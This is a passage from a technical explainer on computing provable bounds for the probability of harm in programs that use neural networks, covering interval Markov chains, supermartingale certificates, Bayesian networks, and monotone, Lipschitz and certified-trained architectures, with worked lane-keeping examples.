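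If the program draws the network's weights as well, normal mixtures are a natural choice. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted combination of normal distributions. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, study networks with normally distributed weights and a fixed input. The first weighted sum is then normal. They replace this normal distribution with points, apply the activation function to each point, and apply the next layer's random weights. Each point becomes a normal distribution, and together these form a mixture. To keep the mixture small, they merge similar components before the next layer:

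```
error after layer  =  L of layer × (error before layer + error from merging
                                     + error from replacing with points)
```

The paper proves that the result bounds the true W2 error and that the error can be made as small as desired. For a toy network with two hidden layers of one unit each, a mixture of five normal distributions had a proved error bound of 0.12. In the worst case, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. Adams and colleagues report that a few units usually account for most of the variance, so many units need only one point. The bound still multiplies errors from early layers by the Lipschitz constant of every later layer.

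A program that adds normal noise to a fixed network's output also produces a mixture, because the noise turns each propagated point into a normal distribution. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) uses such mixtures in a controller and derives closed-form bounds on the Wasserstein error.

The steering program depends on the relationship between x1 and y, which even an accurate mixture for y alone does not capture. Propagating the pair (x, y) together preserves this relationship. The map from x to (x, y) has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(1 + L²), which is 2.24 in the example, only about 12% more than L. The points then have to cover the draws x as well as the output y.

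## Networks applied repeatedly over many time steps

A program that simulates a moving system calls its network on every pass through a loop to compute the next state from the current one, then adds random noise. A small gap between the lower and upper bounds for one step becomes large over many steps. If the probability of harm on the next step is between 0.001 and 0.003, whatever has happened so far, then the probability of harm within n steps is between 1 − 0.999ⁿ and 1 − 0.997ⁿ.

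| Steps | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.260 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.950 | 0.318 |

To get a gap of 0.01 after 100 steps, the one-step gap would have to be about 0.0001.

The risk usually depends on the current state, so an analysis has to track that state. Treating every draw in the run as an input to one large program would need 10¹⁰⁰ boxes for 100 steps, with one draw per step and ten slices per draw. An interval Markov chain, the kind of abstraction Dalrymple recommended in his forum reply, records only which cell the state is in, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

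### From a loop to an interval Markov chain

In the following program, s is a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The network halves that distance at every step, and gusts of wind push the car about.

```
s = 0
repeat 100 times:
    m = ReLU(s)/2 - ReLU(-s)/2
    s = m + sample normal(0, 0.25)
    harmful if s > 1 or s < -1
```

The true probability of harm within 100 steps is about 0.05.

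The method first partitions the states into cells. Three are enough here: "centre" (at most 0.5 from the middle), "edge" (0.5 to 1) and "off the road" (beyond 1). Once the car is off the road, it stays there. The method then bounds the network on each cell. From the centre, m is at most 0.25 from the middle, and from the edge, m is between 0.25 and 0.5 from the middle.

The noise then turns these ranges into intervals for the transition probabilities. For example, if m is 0.5, the edge of the road is two standard deviations away, so the car leaves the road with probability 0.0228. If m is 0.25, the edge is three standard deviations away, and the probability is 0.00135.

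| From | To centre | To edge | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.840 to 0.954 | 0.045 to 0.159 | 0.00006 to 0.00135 |
| Edge | 0.500 to 0.840 | 0.159 to 0.477 | 0.00135 to 0.0228 |

The last stage works backwards from the end of the run. With no steps left, the probability of future harm is 0 on the road and 1 off it. For each additional step, the method finds the worst distribution that each row allows. It gives every destination its minimum probability, then assigns the remainder to the most dangerous destinations first, up to their maximums. In the row for the edge, the minimums add up to 0.660. Of the remaining 0.340, 0.021 goes to "off the road" and 0.319 goes to "edge", which leaves nothing extra for the centre.

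With one step left, the worst-case probability of harm is 0.0014 from the centre and 0.0228 from the edge. With two steps left, it is 0.0061 from the centre and 0.0343 from the edge. After 100 rounds, the upper bound from the centre is 0.469. Assigning the remaining probability to the safest destinations first gives a lower bound of 0.013. Splitting each of the two road cells in half narrows the interval to between 0.021 and 0.160, which is still wide for a true value of 0.05.

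### Why the worst case is pessimistic

The bounds are sound because every position in a cell produces a distribution that the cell's row allows. The calculation covers every sequence of such distributions, including the real one and many impossible ones. To match the worst case in the lane example, a real car would have to land exactly at the outer limit of its current cell at all 100 steps.

Papers on these models describe the worst case as an adversary who picks a distribution from the allowed set at each step. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) assumes the "dynamic" uncertainty model, in which the adversary may pick a different probability every time the run returns to the same state. This is especially pessimistic when the interval of allowed probabilities describes something fixed but unknown, such as the friction of a road. Suppose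 a run visits a state twice, moves left each time with the same unknown probability p between 0.1 and 0.9, and causes harm only if it moves left on the first visit and right on the second. The probability of harm is p·(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. An adversary who can change p between visits can raise it to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 by choosing p = 0.9 on the first visit and p = 0.1 on the second.

Intervals can also allow distributions that no position in the cell produces. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six regions and a noise variable divided into five slices of probability 1/5 each. The interval model allows the next state to fall in the first three regions with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. These probabilities are impossible because one of the slices always carries the state into the fifth or sixth region.

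Their remedy is to keep the noise slices in the model. Each slice has a fixed probability and leads to a known set of regions, and the adversary can only choose where the state lands within that set. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same partitions of states and noise, this is at least as tight as the interval model, even if the interval model also bounds the probabilities of groups of regions. It takes more memory, because the model has to store a set of regions for every cell, action and noise slice. It would not help in the lane example, where a real position produces the worst distribution and only smaller cells help.

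### Learned models of motion

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) applies the method to systems whose next state is the output of a neural network plus normal noise. A controller can switch between several such networks, and the aim is to find the switching strategy with the highest worst-case probability of success.

The method first changes coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction, then divides the new space into a grid of cells. On each cell, linear bound propagation encloses the network's output. The probability of moving to a given destination cell is largest when the mean is as close as possible to that cell's centre, and smallest when it is as far away as possible. The method computes these probabilities without sampling, as box splitting does for independent normal draws. It counts any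 state outside the region of interest as a failure.

The algorithm then splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty and repeats the analysis. Adams and colleagues tested it on a laptop processor with three sets of networks.

| State variables | Hidden layers × units | Final number of cells | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 (a car overtaking an obstacle) | 4 × 50 | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
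| 5 | 5 × 100 | 15,000 | 2 hours |

In the overtaking task, the car has to avoid the obstacle and eventually reach a target, with no limit on the number of steps. Selective splitting used about a fifth of the cells that a uniform grid of the finest size would have needed. A map shows which starting positions have a success probability of at least 0.95, which have a lower one and which are undecided. Adams and colleagues describe the final bounds as tight, but they report them as coloured maps and do not compare them with success rates in simulation.

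The number of state variables limits the method more than the size of the networks does. In five dimensions, 15,000 equal cells amount to only about seven intervals per variable. The method also needs smaller cells when the noise is small compared with the range of the network's output on a cell, because otherwise many transition probabilities may be anywhere between almost 0 and almost 1.

### Bayesian neural networks

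A network trained on limited data may predict a system's behaviour inaccurately. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty by giving each weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, compute lower bounds on the probability that a system modelled this way reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe region. One minus this bound is an upper bound on the probability of entering the unsafe region before reaching the goal, although it also counts runs that stay safe but don't reach the goal in time.

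The calculation again runs backwards over a grid of cells. At the last step, the bound is 1 for cells in the goal and 0 elsewhere. For every earlier step and every other cell, the algorithm does the following:

- It sets a threshold v, the largest bound that any nearby cell has at the next step.
- It draws weights from their distribution and widens each draw into a small box of weights.
- It propagates the cell, the action and the weight box through the network with interval bounds, and widens the output by a margin for the noise.
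- It keeps the weight box if every state in the resulting output box has a bound of at least v.

The cell's new bound is v multiplied by the probability of the kept weight boxes and by the probability that the noise stays within its margin. Unlucky draws can make the bound loose, but it remains valid. An earlier version of the weight boxes handled a single prediction. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2025) uses weight boxes to bound such predictions from above as well as below, for networks with more than 16,000 inputs.

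In the main experiments, an agent with two position and two velocity variables has to steer around obstacles. Certifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores. Wicker and colleagues compared a policy learned in the usual way with one chosen to maximise the lower bound.

| Obstacles | Policy | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
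| V1 | learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| V1 | maximised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| V2 | learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| V2 | maximised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag | learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Zigzag | maximised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 91.0% |

The gap between the simulated result and the lower bound shrinks from about 0.6 to between 0.15 and 0.34 when the choice of policy takes the bound into account. The two columns are only roughly comparable because the lower bound is averaged over all cells, including those next to obstacles.

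The noise margin alone makes long runs hard to certify. Wicker and colleagues choose a margin that contains the noise in each variable with probability 0.99. With four variables, every step multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴, or 0.961. The bound is therefore at most 0.67 for a cell that needs ten steps to reach the goal, and at most 0.13 for one that needs fifty.

This is hard to reconcile with the table. For the maximised policy on V1, the average bound among cells with a bound above 0 is 0.789/0.808, or 0.976. No cell outside the goal can exceed 0.961, so at least 40% of those cells would have to lie inside the goal, which seems like a lot for a place the agent has to travel to.

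Deeper networks gave looser bounds. With layers of 12 units, the average bound fell from 0.811 for one layer to 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Drawing more weight boxes raised the three-layer average bound to 0.867 but took 1.5 times as long. In higher dimensions a full grid was infeasible, so Wicker and colleagues certified only a single step towards a nearby goal. With 48 dimensions, the bound for that step was about 0.5.

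The guarantee holds for a program that draws new weights at every step. Drawing the weights once better describes a world with one fixed but unknown behaviour. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability of drawing weights that make a car drift to the left, and that ten drifts in a row cause a crash. The probability of a crash in ten steps is 0.1 if the program draws the weights once, but 10⁻¹⁰ if it redraws them at each step. A bound for the program that redraws its weights could therefore badly understate the danger when the weights are fixed.

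### Certificates that avoid unrolling

A supermartingale certificate bounds the probability of ever reaching harm without following the run step by step. It is a function V of the state that satisfies three conditions:

```
V(s) ≥ 0                              for every state s
V(s) ≥ 1                              for every harmful state s
average of V(next state) ≤ V(s)       for every state s that is not harmful
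```

If all three hold, the probability of ever reaching harm from s is at most V(s). In the proof, each run stops when it reaches harm. The average of V over all runs never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most V(s). At that point, V is at least 1 for every run that has reached harm and at least 0 for every other run, so the average is at least the probability that harm has occurred.

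If the lane program's loop runs forever, harm is certain eventually, because the wind pushes the car off the road with a probability of at least 0.00006 at every step. No certificate can give a useful bound in that case. For a fixed number of steps n, one can relax the third condition to let the average of V rise by up to c per step. The same argument then bounds the probability of harm by V(s) + c·n.

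For the lane program, V(s) = exp(5·(s² − 1)) works with c = 0.00435. The car starts with V = 0.007, so the bound for 100 steps is about 0.44. This is slightly better than the 0.469 from the interval Markov chain with two road cells. It also needs no partition, but someone has to find a good V.

In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to serve as V, a method they first presented at a conference in 2023. Training adjusts the network on sampled states to satisfy the conditions and make V small at the start. A solver then searches all states for one that violates a condition. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and training resumes. If it finds none, V is a valid certificate.

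The tests covered 17 small programs with ten runs each, and the table shows the average bounds for five of the programs. The comparison method, which finds the best linear V, took less than half a second, while the neural method took between about 6 seconds and 4 minutes.

| Program | Linear V | Neural V |
|---|---|---|
| cliff_crossing (robot on a road beside a cliff) | 0.4546 | 0.0591 |
| repulse100 (robot drifting away from a hazard) | 0.0991 | 0.0268 |
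| faulty_concave (hardware with a varying fault rate) | 0.1819 | 0.1356 |
| faulty_loop (hardware with a constant fault rate) | 0.0181 | 0.0184 |
| persist_2d | none found | 0.1175 |

A neural certificate can still be extremely loose when harm is rare. In repulse100, the robot starts at position 10 and moves up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability until it falls below 0, and harm means exceeding 100. The function V(x) = r^(x − 101), where r is the golden ratio (about 1.618), is a much tighter certificate. A move up multiplies V by 1.618 and a move down multiplies it by 0.382, so V stays constant on average. This bounds the probability of harm by r⁻⁹¹, or about 10⁻¹⁹, so the neural bound is more than 10¹⁷ times too high. The network in that test had only three ReLU units, so it was made of a few straight pieces and could not closely follow an exponential curve.

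Soundness depends only on the final check, in which the solver must establish the conditions for every state and the average of V after one step must be exact. Abate and colleagues sometimes estimate that average by sampling during training, but the solver always uses an exact formula. They also build V so that its output can never be negative.

The formula must also match the program. In the published listing of faulty_loop, a counter starts at 0 and has to reach 10. Each pass has a 0.001 chance of a fault, and otherwise advances the counter with probability 0.5. The overall probability of a fault is then 0.0198, above both bounds in the table. If the counter starts at 1, the probability is 0.0178, below both, so the tested program probably differs slightly from the printed one.

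In these tests, the certificate V is a neural network, but the programs contain none. If the loop also calls a network, the noise in each step passes through both networks, and a tool has to bound the average of V after one step for every state. It can do this by slicing the noise, as an interval run slices its draws. This again requires splitting both states and noise, although only for one step. The checks in these tests already took up to 85 seconds, with certificates of at most four units.

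## Network architectures that are easier to bound

Developers who train a network for a generative program can choose one that is easy to bound, as Abu Zaid and colleagues did with their flow. Developers can restrict the network's weights, activation functions, training or size. Each restriction makes bounds faster to compute or tighter, but may stop the network from fitting its data.

### Monotone networks

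A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others held fixed, never lowers the output (or never raises it). Suppose f never falls when any input rises, and take a box whose inputs run from l1 to u1, l2 to u2 and so on. For any point x in the box, one can start at the lower corner and raise the inputs to their values in x one at a time. The output never falls on the way, and it never falls again on the way from x to the upper corner:

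```
f(l1, l2, ..., ld) ≤ f(x1, l2, ..., ld) ≤ ... ≤ f(x1, x2, ..., xd)
                   ≤ f(u1, x2, ..., xd) ≤ ... ≤ f(u1, u2, ..., ud)
```

If a network's output never decreases when an input increases, its minimum over a box of inputs is at the corner where every input is smallest, and its maximum is at the corner where every input is largest. Two runs of the network therefore give the exact output range. If the output instead falls as some input rises, the minimum uses that input's largest value and the maximum uses its smallest.

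The two-unit network is monotone on the half of the square where x2 is at least 0, so its values at the corners of a box there give its exact range on that box. For x1 from 0.5 to 0.6 and x2 from 0 to 0.1, that range is 1 to 1.2, while interval propagation gave 0.9 to 1.3.

The same proof works for a whole program. The steering program computes s = x1 − y/2. The slope of y in x1 is the number of active units, which is at most 2, so s never falls as x1 rises. When x2 is zero or more, the second unit is on only if the first is, so as x2 rises, y never falls and s never rises. The largest s on this half of the square is therefore 0, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Since x2 and −x2 give the same s, this is also the largest s on the whole square, so a single run and a check of the slopes prove that harm is impossible. An analysis that used only the exact range of y could never bring the upper bound below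 1/4.

Monotonicity also limits how many boxes stay undecided. On a grid with n slices per draw, the boxes form diagonals in which the upper corner of each box is the lower corner of the next. An undecided box has a safe lower corner and a harmful upper corner, so every earlier box on its diagonal is safe and every later one is harmful. Each diagonal therefore has at most one undecided box, and for d uniform draws the undecided mass is at most d/n. An ordinary network has no such limit because its decision boundary can cross the same diagonal many times. Even with monotonicity, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of draws.

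The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to allow only weights of zero or more, since ReLU never decreases. Interval propagation then amounts to running the network at the lowest and highest corners of the input box, and its bounds are exact. However, ReLU is convex, and *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that such a network can represent only convex functions, which excludes a curve that rises and then levels off. Sigmoid units avoid this limit but are harder to train. The paper proves that three hidden layers can approximate any monotone function if they alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, min(0, z).

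Often only some inputs have a monotone effect. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a construction by Runje and Shankaranarayana for such networks. The first layer's weights are non-negative for inputs that should raise the output, non-positive for inputs that should lower it, and unconstrained for the rest. All later weights are non-negative. The two-unit network fits this construction, with x1 as an increasing input and x2 as an unconstrained one. An analysis can then set each monotone input to an endpoint of its range and search only over the unconstrained inputs.

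Developers can also train an unrestricted network with a penalty on slopes of the wrong sign and certify the result afterwards. The penalty usually applies only at training points, so a solver has to prove that the slopes have the right sign everywhere else. Sartor and colleagues caution that this can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

On five datasets, the proposed design matched or beat eight other monotone models. Its mean squared error in predicting cars' fuel economy was 7.3, compared with 10.3 for a network with non-negative weights and sigmoid units. All the models compared were monotone, so the results don't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

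The restriction does no harm if the real relation is monotone. For example, stopping distance rises with speed, and a camera's chance of detecting a pedestrian falls with distance. The risk of leaving a lane is not monotone in the car's position, because a car can drift off either side. A program can still use a monotone network for the car's motion and check both lane edges outside the network, as the lane program does.

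### Layers with a known Lipschitz constant

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, and multiplying its output by K gives a network with constant K. This avoids the semidefinite programs that ordinary networks need for a good estimate. One run at the centre c of a box then bounds the output:

```
f(c) − K·r  ≤  f(x)  ≤  f(c) + K·r,    r = distance from centre to corner
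```

For the same example box, this gives 0.96 to 1.24, which is tighter than interval propagation and looser than the corner runs.

Designers usually make the weight matrices orthogonal, so multiplying by them preserves lengths. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes three ways to do this. A penalty during training brings the matrices close to orthogonal but gives no strict guarantee. Alternatively, the network can compute each matrix from free parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the exponential of A − Aᵀ. The training algorithm can also keep each matrix orthogonal at every update.

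ReLU fits badly with layers whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and a ReLU network can write it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both weight matrices then have norm √2. Scaling each down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a ReLU network with norm-bounded weights has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it is linear. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the entries of every inactive unit set to zero. Setting a nonzero entry to zero shortens the gradient, and the bounded matrices cannot lengthen it again, so every unit that affects the output has to stay active, which makes the network linear.

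Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values in each group of units. Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves the vector's length. For example, with groups of two, the first layer can compute x/√2 and −x/√2, and sorting them gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|. Anil and colleagues prove that norm-bounded GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof defines distance as the largest change in any input and doesn't directly apply to Euclidean distance.

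ReLU also works if the layer has a connection that carries the input past the units, since x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that networks of this kind can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) compares GroupSort networks, restricted to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, with unrestricted ReLU networks on small regression tasks whose target functions have a constant of 1. Without noise in the data, the ReLU networks fitted slightly better, but their constants exceeded 1. With noise, the ReLU networks overfitted and their constants rose to about 2.7, while the GroupSort networks had both a better fit and smaller constants.

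The loss of accuracy is larger in image classification. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained orthogonal networks with up to two billion parameters. The largest classified 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers exceed 80%. Its certified accuracy was 41.2%, which is the share of images for which the label was correct and provably no change of Euclidean length up to 36/255 could alter it. The loss is smaller for larger networks. On a 400-class version of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy for changes of length up to 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

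Euclidean certificates suit boxes poorly when there are many inputs, because the corners of a box lie far from its centre. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image may change by 2/255, a corner is 111/255 from the centre. Hu and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter network on such images (the CIFAR-10 dataset). It had an accuracy of 81.5% and certified 45.9% of images at the slightly smaller distance of 108/255. Networks trained specifically for boxes certify 64% of images for the 2/255 box at about the same accuracy.

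Brau and colleagues caution that standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, because the inputs multiply each other, so the approach excludes ordinary transformers. They also caution that some certificates have been wrong. A common algorithm for estimating how far a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so if it stops early, the constant is too small and the certified distance too large. Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in one published certifier to get a model certified on 98.42% of test digits, even though misclassified images lay within the certified distance.

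### Training with bounds in the loss

Certified training leaves the architecture alone and trains the network to have tight bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that interval bound propagation is at the core of all recent leading methods. In its basic form, the training loss is

```
κ · loss(output at x)  +  (1 − κ) · loss(worst output the intervals allow near x)
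```

The second term covers a small box around each training example. Reducing κ during training moves the emphasis from accuracy to provability.

Each layer multiplies the half-widths of the intervals by the absolute values of its weights, so the second term favours small weights and units that stay off, which add no width. In the two-unit network, consider the box with both inputs between 0 and 0.5. The second unit is undecided there, and interval propagation bounds y between 0 and 1.5. If training subtracts 0.5 from that unit's input, the unit is off throughout the box and the bounds become 0 and 1, which proves the box safe. But the output at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0 also falls from 1 to 0.5. On the whole square, the altered network's probability of harm is 13/64, about 0.203, instead of 0.3125.

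Having fewer undecided units also helps linear bound propagation, which approximates only those units, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Branch and bound has less to split as well.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, show fit and bound width side by side. To check their software, they retrained networks with published settings on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by 2/255. Linear bounds gave a lower bound on the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and robustly, and a search for misclassified images gave an upper bound.

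| Training method | Accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 67.3% | 54.0% | 57.8% | 3.9 points |
| IBP | 67.4% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 4.3 points |
| SABR | 79.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% | 17.8 points |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 50.1% | 68.8% | 18.7 points |

IBP propagates the whole box, and CROWN-IBP adds linear bounds for the last layers of the calculation. SABR propagates only a smaller box around a point found by an attack, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss at such a point. More accurate networks have a wider gap. The same order holds for changes of 8/255, where accuracy rises from 46.8% to 54.3% and the gap from 2.6 to 5.7 points.

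Much of the extra width comes from the fast verifier. The original SABR publication reported 62.8% with branch and bound, close to the upper bound in the table, but that method takes a lot of computation. Certifying the best SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues found for this task took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

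Kaulen and colleagues also tuned all settings of each method together and recorded the best trade-offs. With changes of 2/255, SABR reached an accuracy of 82.0% with 64.1% certified, and IBP reached 71.4% with 55.5% certified. Ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With changes of 8/255, all methods certified about 35% at best and had accuracies of 50 to 56%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from tuning on the test images, as is common in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse at 2/255.

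For a generative program, the size of the training boxes also affects how tight the bounds are. A network trained on boxes of width 4/255 around its data may have loose bounds on the much wider boxes an analysis starts with, or on draws unlike any training example.

### Small and binarised networks

Exact methods benefit most from small networks. With five inputs, a layer of 50 units can have about 2.4 million linear regions, but a layer of ten has at most 638. Removing individual weights helps less. Each input then reaches the output through fewer units, so less correlation is lost, but the number of dimensions falls only when an input loses all its connections. Small networks are sometimes enough, as in the census benchmark by Boetius and colleagues, where larger networks predicted income no better than one with ten units. Changing the activation function may also reduce the number of linear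 regions, since GroupSort networks had fewer than ReLU networks in two regression examples.

Binarised networks restrict weights and activations to −1 and 1. A unit then only counts how many of its inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, translate these counting rules into binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one input at a time and merge cases with the same future. Suppose a unit has 100 binary inputs and is on if at least 50 match. The diagram only has to track the number of matches so far, so it needs 2,550 nodes, although there are about 10³⁰ input combinations. If the inputs are independent, one pass from the end of the diagram to its start gives the exact probability:

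```
P(node) = p · P(next node if the input matches)
          + (1 − p) · P(next node if it does not)
```

The result has no undecided mass and needs no integral over a polytope. But a diagram for several units must track a count for each one, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of units. The program must also convert continuous draws into binary inputs, which discards detail about the situation.

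### Fit against bound width

Developers choose the learned parts of a world model, so they can restrict them to networks that are easier to bound. A certified bound of 0 to 0.7 on a probability is too loose to be useful. Dalrymple's plan for safe AI depends on tight bounds, and architecture affects tightness at least as much as the choice of verifier does. But a network too simple to fit the data yields a tight bound on the wrong model.

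A bound on the real probability of harm must account for both the width of the certified interval and the model's error. Let m be the probability that the model is wrong about whether a run is harmful. If the certified interval for the model runs from a to b, the real probability lies between a − m and b + m, an interval of width b − a + 2m. Suppose the two-unit network matches reality exactly, and a developer replaces that network with the simpler 2·ReLU(x1). A single cut at x1 = 1/2 proves that the simple model's probability of harm is exactly 0.25. The two models give different answers on two triangles with a combined probability of 1/16, so the real probability lies between 0.1875 and 0.3125, a width of 0.125. Interval propagation on the two-unit network with 400 boxes gave 0.275 to 0.35, a width of 0.075. The simple model would give a narrower interval only if the two-unit network were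 also wrong about more than 2.5% of runs.

For rare harms, this comparison favours accuracy. Certifying a probability below one in a million requires m to be below one in a million too. Showing that from data with 95% confidence would take three million checks against real outcomes without a disagreement. A restriction based on a known physical relation doesn't remove the need for these checks, because a monotone or Lipschitz network can still learn the wrong curve. But it makes the network less likely to go wrong between data points, and it doesn't reduce accuracy if the relation is real. A restriction chosen only to speed up the verifier, such as one-bit weights, has no such justification, so developers should compare the restricted model with a less restricted one on data that neither has used.
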